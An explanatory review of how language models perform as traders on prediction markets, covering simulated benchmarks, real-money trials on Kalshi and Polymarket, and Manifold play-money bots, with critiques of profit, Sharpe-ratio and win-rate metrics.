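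The baseline is an imperfect yardstick for this purpose because both sides of every market tie under it, so the tie-breaking convention decides all of its bets. In the main description of the betting rule, ties go to Yes, but in a formula in the appendix they go to No. If the baseline always bought Yes, and Yes contracts were generally overpriced, it would also lose money for that reason.

The models also lost money even though all five in the table had a smaller calibration error than the market baseline. A theorem in the appendix helps to explain why better calibration wasn't enough. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and its disagreements with the market are symmetric, so that its forecasts are above the price as often and by as much as they are below. Suppose also that the price adds no information about the outcome once the forecast is known. Yang and colleagues prove that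 this forecaster's average profit per contract is the same on Yes bets as on No bets. Their proof also implies that this profit equals the average size of the disagreement, so the forecaster makes money.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. It fails for the calibrated forecaster who answers 0.50 to every question, because the market price still contains information about which events are more likely. When the prices are right, that forecaster's bets break even before the spread and lose money after it.

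### One bet on Toronto FC

One bet from Prophet Arena shows how much a cheap contract can affect a model's return. The market price implied an 11% chance that the soccer club Toronto FC would win a match, while OpenAI's o3-mini estimated 30%. Under the one-dollar rule, o3-mini bought about nine contracts at 11 cents each. Toronto won, and the $1 bet paid about $9.

Averaged over 100 one-dollar bets, that payout adds nine cents per dollar, nearly enough to bring a forecaster with the market baseline's results back to even. Over 1,367 bets, it adds about 0.7 cents per dollar. GPT-5 led Grok-4 by 7.9 cents per dollar. If each event counts as one dollar, twelve wins like Toronto's would account for the entire lead.

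The win is also weak evidence that 30% was a better estimate than 11%, since a team with an 11% chance wins about one match in nine. O3-mini's Brier score is better than the market price's by about 0.30 if Toronto wins and worse by about 0.08 if it doesn't. If the market was right, o3-mini's score is worse by 0.036 on average, but its expected profit before costs is zero.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that returns vary a lot, because models earn little or nothing on most events and a great deal on a few. To adjust for this, they also report each model's Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit divided by the standard deviation of the profits. Every ratio is negative, from −0.013 for o3 to −0.184 for a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

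When models lose money, the risk adjustment favors those with more variable returns. If two models each lose ten cents per dollar, and the standard deviation of their returns is $1 for one and $2 for the other, their Sharpe ratios are −0.10 and −0.05, so the more erratic model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.1 lost the least per dollar but ranks 14th by Sharpe ratio, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 cents per dollar and ranks third.

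### PolyBench

In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) let models choose their bets and charged them the prices in the order book. They recorded 38,666 Polymarket markets and related news between February 6 and 12, 2026. Seven models made predictions for the 5,097 markets that had news, a usable order book and an outcome by February 21, so the results concern questions that settled within about two weeks.

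For each trade, a model names a contract and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The benchmark ignores trades with a confidence below 0.6. For the rest, it multiplies the confidence by a base amount of $10 to set the budget, then spends it on the cheapest offers in the recorded order book. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.80 has $8. If the book contains ten contracts at 40 cents and plenty more at 50 cents, the model gets ten contracts for the first $4 and eight for the other $4. If the contracts win, the profit is $10, compared with $12 if every contract had cost 40 cents.

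The confidence-weighted return is the total profit from all trades divided by the total amount spent. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had a return of 17.6%, or $17.60 in profit for every $100 spent on contracts.

| Model | Bets won | Average confidence | Unweighted return | Confidence-weighted return | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 0.859 | 11.1% | 17.6% | 0.02 |
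| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 0.855 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 0.01 |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 0.871 | −12.4% | −9.2% | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 0.838 | −15.3% | −11.4% | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 0.862 | −15.9% | −12.1% | −0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 0.836 | −19.4% | −17.8% | −0.22 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 0.808 | −26.1% | −25.2% | −0.22 |

The share of bets a model wins doesn't reflect the price it paid for each contract. Gemini won three quarters of its bets but earned only about a third as much per dollar as MiMo, which won 62%. Trinity lost more than half of its bets but lost less money than Grok, which won most of its bets.

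MiMo's profit is less secure than it looks, because its Sharpe ratio implies that the return on a single trade had a standard deviation of around 500%, which would require some very large wins. Cheng and colleagues mark several trades that returned over 1,000%. A contract must cost less than about nine cents to return that much, so for each of these trades a model had given a probability of at least 60% to an outcome that the market priced as very unlikely, and the outcome happened.

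Multiplying the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of trades gives the average profit's distance from zero in standard errors. If each model made about 5,100 trades, the maximum possible, MiMo's average profit is roughly 1.4 standard errors above zero and Gemini's is roughly 0.7. Neither would normally count as a clear profit. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are much clearer, at more than ten standard errors below zero if those models traded in most of the markets. This calculation treats every bet as independent, although many of the markets belonged to the same event.

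The stake formula is also flawed because it depends on the model's confidence and ignores the price. Suppose a model gives a 20-cent contract a 60% chance and a 90-cent contract a 95% chance. It stakes $6 on the first and $9.50 on the second, even though its estimates imply an average return of 200% on the first and less than 6% on the second. If the model gave the 20-cent contract a 40% chance, it couldn't buy the contract at all, even though the implied average return would be 100%.

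All seven models did better with confidence weighting than without it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models can tell to some degree when they are likely to be right. But the models also saw the prices, and they may have reported higher confidence in higher-priced contracts. The weighting would then move money from cheap contracts to expensive ones, which helps any model that does badly on longshots. A table of returns by contract price would help to separate the two explanations.

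For the three models that Cheng and colleagues break down by category, confidence stayed between 0.8 and 0.9 in every category, while returns were good in politics and very poor in cryptocurrency. The models did better on trades that they labeled as reactions to news. Five of the seven made money on these trades, including three that lost money overall. But the Sharpe ratios for these trades are 0.04 or lower, so a few large wins may explain the profits.

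Cheng and colleagues repeated the simulation for the two profitable models with base amounts of up to $1,000. Returns held steady for base amounts up to about $100, then fell as the trades used up the best offers. MiMo's returns persisted at larger amounts than Gemini's. The return formula does not include fees.

The benchmark also reports annualized yields, which are best ignored. It multiplies each trade's return by 365 and divides by the number of days until settlement, so a 4% gain in one day becomes 1,460% a year. MiMo's annualized yield was 4,067%. MiniMax's was −9,537%, although a trader who pays for contracts in full can't lose more than 100%.

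PolyBench doesn't include a Brier score, so it's hard to tell whether MiMo forecast well or got lucky on a few longshots. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they saw no reliable reference probabilities in such volatile markets. But a Brier score needs only forecasts and outcomes, and they had the outcomes. The real obstacle is that models could skip markets, so each would have been scored on a different set of questions. Cheng and colleagues could have avoided this by asking each model for a probability in every market, including the ones it skipped.

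### LiveTradeBench

In Prophet Arena and PolyBench, a bet's result depends on whether the event happened. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) instead tracked the daily value of each model's accounts. It tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each model managed one account for US stocks and another, starting with $500, that could hold contracts in ten Polymarket markets.

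A model receives its holdings, recent prices and news, then divides its money by percentage among Yes contracts, No contracts and cash. Suppose it puts 20% of its $500 into a Yes contract at 10 cents, which buys 1,000 contracts. If the price rises to 12 cents, the contracts are worth $120, and the account has gained 4%. The simulation makes all trades at the observed prices, so the account never pays the spread.

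Four of the 21 models made money on Polymarket. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 20.5%, Grok-4 gained 7.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B each gained about 1.6%. The median model lost 22%, and the worst, a reasoning version of Qwen3, lost 58%, which would leave about $212 of the original $500. On stocks, all 21 models gained between 1.8% and 6.3%.

These percentages are changes in the value of a whole account, including cash, so Claude Sonnet 3.7's 20.5% isn't comparable with MiMo's 17.6%, which is profit per dollar spent on contracts. The account percentages also depend mostly on price movements. Several of the markets were bets on events in 2025, such as a US recession or an interest-rate rise by the Federal Reserve, and the test ended in October. A model that correctly bet against a recession could have shown a loss in October because other traders had become more worried about one.

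Ten markets is also a very small sample. All the models chose among the same contracts, so one or two price swings could decide much of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 40% over the same period in which its predecessor gained 20.5%. In a market on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, most of the models switched from No to Yes on October 13 and made no profit from the switch. Twenty-one models that react to the same headline in the same way provide much less evidence than 21 independent traders.

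Yu and colleagues compared the returns with scores on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation was −0.38 on Polymarket and close to zero for stocks, and they conclude that general ability doesn't carry over to trading. The evidence for a negative relationship is weak. If the 21 models were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and the models were related, which makes a chance result more likely.

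They also tested whether the models were just guessing by recalculating each account as though its trades had come several days late. The delay made the Polymarket returns about two percentage points worse, so the models' decisions seemed to contain some timely information. But that difference is small next to a median loss of 22%, and a model can respond sensibly to the news while still paying too much for its contracts.

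DeepSeek-R1 lost 13% of its money but had a positive Sharpe ratio of 0.14. This can happen because the Sharpe ratio uses the simple average of daily returns, while the account balance depends on compounded returns. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 40% averages +5% but turns $100 into $90. The betting rules in the previous section raised the same problem. Reporting the final balance alongside the ratio makes it visible.

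### Newer simulations from 2026

PolyBench's ranking, from February 2026, is the most recent of the three. The Prophet Arena and LiveTradeBench figures above are for models available in 2025. Later benchmarks from 2026 have applied simulated trading to other tasks.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests nowcasts, which are estimates of economic figures not yet published. Polymarket runs markets on some of these figures, with a separate contract for each range of values. Every hour, the simulation bets $1 based on a model's current estimate. The fixed stake keeps the return from depending on skill at sizing bets. The simulation bets the same way using a standard statistical method, the Bloomberg consensus and the nowcasts of regional Federal Reserve banks. Because these forecasters face the same prices and betting rule as the models, they provide a better comparison than a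 market baseline alone.

Hourly betting produces many bets but few independent results. A week of betting on one inflation figure yields 168 bets, and a single announcement settles all of them. The number of announcements is therefore a better guide to the sample size than the number of bets.

In *ALPHAOPSBENCH* (2026), a model turns a written trading idea into a program instead of making a forecast. The program then runs on Polymarket data from June 1 to September 1, 2026. Of 783,655 scheduled simulations, 99% ran to the end. But when the evaluators checked whether programs carried out the original idea, only 55 of 360 attempts on controlled tasks passed, and none of 240 attempts on real-world strategies had a confirmed pass. A program can therefore run to the end and report a return for a strategy other than the one described.

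The returns also depended on how the simulator filled orders. One version used past trades to estimate how many contracts were available, and another reconstructed the order book, including delays and partly filled orders. Fees reduce the final total and can also change later trades, because they leave the account with less money. An evaluator who wants to include fees therefore has to charge them during the simulation, as *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) does when it replays Kalshi's order books.

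## Giving agents real money to trade

Most trading simulations assume that a model's orders always go through, but on an exchange someone has to take the other side. Zhang and colleagues built Prediction Arena to test language models under that condition, with real accounts on Kalshi and Polymarket. All six models that traded real money on Kalshi lost a substantial part of it, but the results are weaker evidence about their forecasting than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

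### How Prediction Arena worked

Arcada Labs, the company behind the benchmark, gave each of the six models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, its balance and holdings, and notes on its past wins and losses. It could search the web before deciding what to buy or sell, and no person could overrule its trades. All the models had the same instructions and tools.

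The models were instructed to maximize profit and given two ways to do it. They could bet on an outcome and wait for settlement, or bet on a price movement and sell early. Zhang and colleagues call the second approach market-making, but the models could only take existing offers, not leave their own in the order book for other people to accept. Orders often failed because nobody was offering contracts at the model's price.

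The software also prevented a model from spending more than it had or putting more than 15% of its account into one market. The cap kept a single bet from wiping out an account, but related bets could still lose together. On February 11, Grok 4.20's account fell from $10,196 to $9,279 in under six hours because a group of related positions settled against it.

On Kalshi, the models could trade only in 29 series of markets that Arcada Labs had chosen, such as the daily high temperature in New York. On Polymarket, where the same six models began trading with real money on February 9, they could search the whole exchange.

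### Losses on Kalshi

| Model | Kalshi, to Feb 14 | Kalshi, to March 9 | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi bets won | Polymarket, Feb 9 to March 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% |
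| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.00% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the period up to February 14 as the main comparison. Losses ranged from 4.4% to 26.8% in this first phase, and from 16.0% to 30.8% by March 9. Grok 4.20 led after the first phase, but GLM-4.7 finished ahead of it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to prediction accuracy and discipline about risk, not to market luck. Grok 4.20's record makes this hard to accept. Its largest loss on a single settled bet was $927.64, and it finished $399 behind GLM-4.7, so it would have come first if that bet had broken even.

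The same version of Grok had traded on Kalshi for 23 days before the main test and gained 10.9%. In the main test, it was 15.5% ahead on February 6 but finished with a 20% loss. Its two runs ended 31 percentage points apart, about twice the gap between the best and worst models on March 9. The runs covered different dates, so the difference between them doesn't measure luck alone. Each of the other models had only one Kalshi run, so nobody knows how much a second would have differed.

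The models also bet mostly on weather, which accounted for between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions despite the wider range of markets on the list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Kalshi test worked largely as a weather-forecasting benchmark. The list included three series on daily temperatures, in New York, Miami and Denver. Over 57 days, those series produce about 171 temperatures, and all six models bet on the same ones. The 700 settled positions therefore contain far fewer than 700 independent results.

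### Comparing Kalshi with Polymarket

According to Zhang and colleagues, the six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket over the same dates, February 9 to March 9. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The six Kalshi accounts held a combined $51,720 on February 14 and $45,631 on March 9, a fall of 11.8%. For the loss since February 9 to reach 22.6%, the accounts would have had to lose about $7,200 in the five days before February 14, almost nine tenths of what they lost in the whole first phase.

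This is unlikely, because Gemini 3 Pro had been losing money steadily since mid-January and Grok 4.1 Fast had two of its worst sessions on February 2 and 5. The 22.6% probably includes losses from January, though it doesn't match the 24.0% average for the whole test either. A loss of around 12% on Kalshi is probably a better comparison with the 1.1% on Polymarket.

Grace Li, a co-founder of Arcada Labs and co-author of the study, told La Nación in April 2026 that the freedom to choose markets may explain the large gap that remains, and that the team hadn't realized how much difference this would make. The models might have found questions they understood better, or prices that were less accurate.

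The models may also have put less money at risk on Polymarket. Together they made about 17 trades a day there, compared with 51 on Kalshi. As in LiveTradeBench, returns are calculated on the whole account, including idle cash. GLM-4.7 made 95 trades on Polymarket and lost only 0.09% of its account, which suggests very small bets. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and its 0% return pulls the average toward zero. Calculating the return per dollar spent on contracts would help separate the effect of better choices from that of smaller stakes.

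The highest return in the study came from paper trading. Arcada Labs gave four newer models simulated money on March 6 and measured their results three days later. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% in 76 trades, the study's highest return, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% in 59 trades. The simulated orders always went through, unlike the real-money orders.

Zhang and colleagues note that market movements alone could produce differences of about five percentage points in so short a time. Their abstract still presents Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as evidence that the platform strongly affects which models succeed. But Gemini made no trades on Kalshi, so its results can't show that it chose better bets on one exchange than on the other.

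### What a win rate leaves out

A settlement win rate is the share of positions held to settlement that made money. Grok 4.20 had the highest on Kalshi, 51.9%, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest, 15.4%. (Zhang and colleagues give these same figures for the first phase and for the full 57 days, so at least one set may be mislabeled.)

As PolyBench showed, a win rate means little without the prices paid. If a trader buys the same number of contracts each time and wins 51.9% of its bets, it loses about eight cents per contract at an average price of 60 cents and gains about twelve at 40 cents. A trader with a 15.4% win rate would make an excellent profit on ten-cent contracts. The win rate from random trading also depends on price. Someone who buys correctly priced 90-cent contracts at random wins 90% of the time and makes no profit on average, so Zhang and colleagues are wrong to describe the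 55.2% win rate from Grok 4.20's earlier run as well above a random baseline of 50%.

The Polymarket results show that win rates can be misleading. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets, the highest rate on either exchange according to the study, but still lost 1.85%. GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its settled bets and almost broke even. Grok 4.20 made just 18 trades, so it must have won either 5 of 7 settled bets or 10 of 14.

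Win rates also leave out most of what the models did on Kalshi, where they sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement. Most of the models lost money on average on these early sales. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have sold winning positions too soon or kept losing ones too long. But a taker who sells early also pays the spread, even when the timing is no worse than random.

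Better evidence that accuracy matters is that models whose first purchase in a market was more often on the winning side tended to finish with more money. This is partly true by construction, since traders make money at settlement by buying the winning side. The rankings by settlement win rate and final Kalshi return have a correlation of about 0.66, but unrelated rankings of six models would match at least that well about 9% of the time.

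### Gaming a ranking based on profit

Zhang and colleagues say that live markets provide a ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted". No model can have memorized the outcomes, which supports their claim. But the ranking depends on account balances, and a model can move up the ranking without forecasting better.

The easiest way to rank well on profit is not to trade. Grok 4.1 Fast finished ahead of the other five models on Polymarket because it made no trades. On Kalshi, a model that never traded would have beaten all six.

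A model can also take a large gamble that requires no insight. If it puts the maximum 15% of its account into a correctly priced 20-cent contract and then stops trading, it has a one in five chance of finishing 60% ahead and a four in five chance of finishing 15% behind, before trading costs. Either result would have won the Kalshi contest.

Developers, at least, can also overfit. Zhang and colleagues revised the shared instructions after seeing how models failed, changing the advice on bet sizes and how losing patterns were presented. This is a reasonable way to improve a trading agent, but some of the changes may be fitted to the markets and models they had watched.

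Zhang and colleagues also argue that profit is a harder test than accuracy, and it is harder in the sense that a model earns nothing by copying the market price. But this difficulty makes failure hard to interpret, because a losing model may have forecast worse than the market, or it may have forecast well but traded badly. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the models' stated probabilities with market prices, which the study leaves to future work.

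### The missing baselines

All ten accounts in Prediction Arena, including the four with simulated money, belonged to language models. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a trader that chose its bets at random, one that followed the market price, or one that always bought the favorite.

A random trader in the same markets would show how much of GPT-5.2's 20.5% loss came from the cost of trading. Zhang and colleagues say that spreads on prediction markets are often two to five cents. Suppose a trader with no insight makes 200 purchases of $100 each at 50 cents and sells every position at 47 cents. It loses $6 each time, or $1,200 in total, which is 12% of a $10,000 account before fees. GPT-5.2 made 452 trades and sold most of its positions early, so without this comparison we can't tell whether its loss reflects bad forecasts or mostly the cost of trading.

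A price follower that bets only when it expects a profit would never trade, so it would keep its $10,000. A trader that always bought favorites would be more informative, because it would show whether a fixed rule could have profited from biases in the prices. If it had made money, a model that did the same would deserve little credit for its judgement.

People's results provide another rough comparison. A Kalshi spokeswoman said that a month of data showed 2.9 unprofitable users for each profitable one, according to Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*, which carries a Wall Street Journal analysis. At that rate, there is about a 17% chance that six users picked at random would all lose money, so the fact that all six models lost is weak evidence that they trade worse than ordinary users. The size of their losses might be stronger evidence if Kalshi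 published comparable figures.

The models were also competing with professionals. One Kalshi trader described in the same article places 60 trades a minute and revises his bids and asks 30 times a second. A model that acts every 15 to 45 minutes, using prices from the start of its turn, will often place its orders after such traders have removed the best offers.

### Other trials with real money

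Few other trials on prediction markets are documented. Li told La Nación that Claude Opus 4.6 had recently made a couple of phenomenal trades in Arcada Labs' internal runs on Polymarket, but the article gives no returns, and an account with a couple of good trades could easily still lose money overall.

Wang and colleagues had an agent called Raven-Agent place real orders on Polymarket, and it made $53.92 over 20 predictions. The account still had $251.01 in open positions, more than enough to turn the profit into a loss. All seven of those positions were bets on No, so the profit may partly reflect Yes contracts tending to be overpriced.

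On the resolved questions in its archive, the agent had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.50 every time. The agent had picked these bets because it disagreed with the price, so they may have been harder than average. Wang and colleagues then replayed the archived decisions under five betting rules. The agent's own rule returned 15.9%, while staking in proportion to its disagreement with the price lost 55.5%. Both figures come from the replay, and the archive matches only 18 decisions to orders that went through.

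One of the agent's decisions shows how it can disagree sharply with the market. On March 20, 2026, the market gave crude oil a 65.4% chance of officially settling at $100 or more by the end of the month. The agent lowered this to 18% in its own forecast, partly because a note on the market's page mentioned oil being above $70 but nothing higher. Traders willing to pay 65 cents with eleven days left presumably knew the current oil price, so the agent may have been relying on an outdated note. Its betting rule recommended putting $1,812 of a $10,000 account on No.

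In *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist describes a similar problem with an agent he built in the winter of 2025–26. The agent ranked Kalshi contracts by how far its forecasts differed from the prices. The top-ranked contract was for Republicans to win both houses of Congress in 2026. The agent's forecast was 52.9%, compared with a market price of 20%, because it mistakenly treated the election as already over. An agent that searches hundreds of markets for large disagreements with the price will find many that are caused by its own errors.

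He made money on one of the agent's suggestions. The market price implied a 50% chance that the Trump administration would release more Epstein documents by December 28. Several models predicted that this was unlikely, and he agreed. He bought No at 50 cents and sold it above 80 cents a few days later, for a 60% return. He chose this bet from a long list that contained obvious errors, so the profit reflects his judgement as well as the agent's. He also says that one trade proves nothing.

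The largest gap between simulated and real results comes from a student thesis, *Algorithmic Trading in Idiosyncratic-Payoff Markets* (Agha, 2026), which ran a changing population of about 500 agents on Polymarket. In 34 days of simulated trading, the agents made a profit of $24.0 million on $1 million. They then made 1,791 trades over 19 days with real money and had a realized loss of 7.2% of the deposits, though gains on open positions roughly offset it.

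Agha attributes the real loss to a programming error that made the system place large bets on Yes when the language model hadn't given any view about the outcome. After he fixed it on April 20, 2026, the system won 82.5% of its next 784 trades and made a profit. This is encouraging, but it covers only eight days, and the system belongs to Agha's company. The error also doesn't explain the $24.0 million simulated profit, 83% of which came from strategies that Agha later banned from real trading because of catastrophic performance.

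Larger trials have taken place in other markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days. The agents traded the same 12 tokens, so their returns were far from independent, and the paper sensibly calculates uncertainty by day instead of by agent. Even so, the researchers have retracted three of their earlier results. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) covers the same deployment and treats the profit data as observational because users configured their own agents. Its strongest causal evidence comes from controlled comparisons made before the agents traded real money.

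Stock-trading contests have had results similar to Prediction Arena's. In Alpha Arena, eight models traded $10,000 each in four two-week contests and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. A blogger who tracked 11 market contests found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. Reporting only the winner of such a contest would make language models look like much better traders than they are.

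### What real orders add and what they cost

Placing real orders is the only direct way to test whether a trading system works on an exchange. It shows how often orders fail, whether the advertised price is still available when an order arrives, and what happens when the software makes a mistake. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent can make money needs this information.

Real-money trials also limit how much an evaluator can learn about forecasting. Prediction Arena risked $60,000 on Kalshi and obtained 700 settled positions, whereas Prophet Arena calculated simulated returns across 72,136 markets. A real bet ties up money until it settles or the agent sells, and larger bets may move the price. Real-money trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Before Prediction Arena's 57-day trial ended, newer versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and GLM were available for the paper-trading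 test.

A live trial is also impossible to repeat, because nobody can give another model the same account on January 12 with the same offers in the order book. Arora and Malpani avoid this problem by replaying Kalshi's order books for four sets of markets. They put a language model, a random trader and a simple rule based on recent price swings through the same episodes. The random trader is a baseline that Prediction Arena lacks, but four episodes are too few to rank models with any confidence.

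Live trials and replays work best together, because a replay can't show how other traders would have responded to an agent's orders. During a live trial, an evaluator could save the order book at every decision, along with the agent's probability and any order that failed. The evaluator could then test later models on the same recorded prices, and check the simulator by comparing its version of the original agent's trades with what happened on the exchange.

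## Using play-money markets such as Manifold

Live trials are much cheaper on Manifold than on Kalshi. An evaluator can place a thousand small bets with about $10 worth of mana, the site's play money. But traders there trade mostly against a program that sets prices by formula, so the formula limits how much a correct forecast can earn.

### How Manifold sets its prices

Traders on Manifold can always buy from a program called an automated market maker, whereas a buyer on Kalshi needs another trader to offer a contract. The program holds a pool of Yes and No shares for each market, and each share pays one mana if its answer turns out to be right.

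Manifold's *Maniswap* describes what happens when a trader spends 10 mana on Yes. The program first turns the 10 mana into 10 Yes shares and 10 No shares, which it can do safely because a Yes share and a No share together always pay one mana. It adds all 20 shares to the pool. It then hands the trader enough Yes shares to bring the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares back to what it was before the bet. If the pool holds Y Yes shares and N No shares, the price of Yes is

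N / (Y + N)

Suppose the pool starts with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so their product is 10,000 and the price of Yes is 50%. A bet of 10 mana on Yes raises both numbers to 110. To restore the product, the Yes shares must fall to 10,000/110, or about 90.9, so the trader receives 19.1 of them. The price is now 110/(110 + 90.9), or about 54.8%. If the trader bets 100 mana instead, both numbers rise to 200 and the Yes shares must fall to 50. The trader receives 150 shares, and the price rises to 80%.

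| Mana spent on Yes | Shares received | Average price paid | Price afterwards | Profit if the event happens | Average profit if its true chance is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19.1 | 0.52 | 54.8% | 9.1 | +5.3 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.67 | 80.0% | 50 | +20 |
| 300 | 375 | 0.80 | 94.1% | 75 | 0 |
| 900 | 990 | 0.91 | 99.0% | 90 | −108 |

This version of the formula covers markets that open at 50%, as most do. For other opening prices, the program keeps Y^w × N^(1−w) constant, where w is the opening probability the market's creator chose. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives the resulting price as wN/(wN + (1 − w)Y). Traders can also post their own offers, called limit orders.

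### What a correct forecast can earn in one market

A trader that knows the event will happen can't make more than 100 mana from this pool, however much it spends. Its profit equals the number of Yes shares it has removed from the original 100, and the last few are extremely expensive. Manifold doesn't let prices go above 99%, so in practice the trader can make at most about 90 mana, by spending about 895.

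A trader who knows only that the true chance is q should buy until the price reaches q, as in Hanson's market scoring rules. The average profit is then

100 × (1 − 2√(q(1 − q)))

which comes to 2 mana if q is 60%, 20 mana if it is 80% and 40 mana if it is 90%. An evaluator who simulated a 100-mana bet at the displayed price of 50% would credit the trader with 200 shares. At a true chance of 80%, the simulated profit would average 60 mana, three times what the trader could really make.

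A bigger account doesn't raise this limit. A trader can earn more in the same market only if others push the price back or add shares to the pool. Total profit on Manifold therefore depends heavily on how many markets an agent enters and how large those markets' pools are.

The displayed price can also make a purchase look immediately profitable. After the 100-mana bet, the trader's 150 shares appear to be worth 120 mana at the displayed price of 0.80, but selling them all back to the pool would return only the original 100.

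### Language-model bots on Manifold

The clearest test of a language model on Manifold is the Motley Bot Challenge, which the user CDBiddulph ran in December 2024. According to the contest's page on Manifold, he chose about 1,000 markets at random from those due to close around the end of the year. A bot could bet one mana on Yes or No, or do nothing. It had to place all its bets on December 1, so it couldn't profit from later news.

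The only entrant was CDBiddulph's own bot, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bot gave a probability without seeing the market price, then bet on whichever side its forecast favored. It bet in 913 markets and lost 24 mana, or 2.6% of its stakes. Even if every price had been 50%, random betting would have produced gains or losses of around 30 mana, so the result is consistent with no skill.

CDBiddulph blamed the bot's losses on markets that were already close to settled. In one, the price was 97% and Claude's forecast was 88%, so the bot bought No and lost. Being close to settled doesn't explain the losses by itself, because correctly priced shares break even on average, even at 3%. Another user suggested that traders let prices lag in December as the deadline on end-of-year questions approaches. If the true chance was 99% when the price was 97%, a bet on No would lose two thirds of its stake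 on average.

The contest page doesn't include a Brier score, but CDBiddulph published each forecast with the market price at the time, so anyone can calculate the bot's Brier advantage.

Terminator2, an agent that a user called marbinner built on Claude Opus 4.6, has far more freedom. It checks its markets about every 20 minutes, has a second model review its estimates, and places limit orders at a third of the Kelly stake. Its website lists mistakes that cost it mana. The largest loss was 429 mana across four markets on the release of GPT-5.4. Its estimate of the chance that it was wrong rose from 20% to 92%, but it never sold. In another market, it sold 100 shares at once and moved the price from 55% to 92%, which cost it about 25 mana. The list leaves out successful trades, so it doesn't show whether the account made money overall.

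The Manifold account CalibratedGhosts describes itself as three more Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Terminator2 has posted that agents like these tend to bet on the same questions about AI and technology. Several bots might therefore have profited from the same few correct guesses about product launches.

Crucible AI's *Six AI agents, scored on real prediction-market events* (2026) reports both Brier scores and profits for 33 markets on Manifold and Polymarket. Crucible AI calculated the profits by applying quarter Kelly stakes to a simulated $100 bankroll.

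| Agent | Markets | Brier score | Simulated profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk (Claude Opus 4.7) | 30 | 0.035 | +$30 |
| Echo (Claude Haiku 4.5, told to follow the price) | 33 | 0.040 | −$13 |
| Sage (Claude Opus 4.7) | 32 | 0.040 | +$43 |
| Mirror (GPT-5) | 32 | 0.040 | +$42 |
| Magpie (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 32 | 0.043 | +$43 |

Magpie had the worst Brier score and tied for the highest profit. The sixth entry, Crowd, is synthetic. These figures are weak evidence of forecasting ability, though, because the agents made their predictions after the markets had resolved, and Crucible AI acknowledges that some agents may have known the outcomes. Hawk's lead over Echo also comes from a slightly different set of markets.

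### Where a bot's mana comes from

A Manifold balance can grow even if its owner makes no good bets. Traders on Terminator2's market *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* asked whether a bot called Dagonet had already met the target. Dagonet's record was hard to interpret because its total deposits were minus 287,000 mana, a figure that mixed loans, bonuses and withdrawals with trading.

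Suppose a bot starts with 1,000 mana, receives 300 in bonuses and 400 in loans, and finishes with 1,500. Its balance has grown by 50%, but it has lost 200 mana by trading. An evaluator should subtract every transfer from the final balance, or add up the profit on each bet.

The pool is another source of easy mana. If a trader spends 100 mana on Yes in the earlier example and the event happens, the trader makes 50 mana. The pool, which cost 100 mana to create, is left with 50 Yes shares worth 50 mana. The trader's entire profit comes from whoever funded the pool, so a trader can profit without any other trader making a mistake.

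This subsidy rewards bots that arrive early. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) sampled 6,272 Manifold markets on events outside the creator's own life. About 90% opened at the default price of 50%, but only 41.9% of the sample resolved Yes. If the markets that opened at 50% also resolved Yes 41.9% of the time, a bot could profit without reading the questions by buying No in each new market until the price fell to 41.9%. With a pool of 100 shares on each side, it would spend about 18 mana per market for an average profit of 1.3 mana, a return of 7%.

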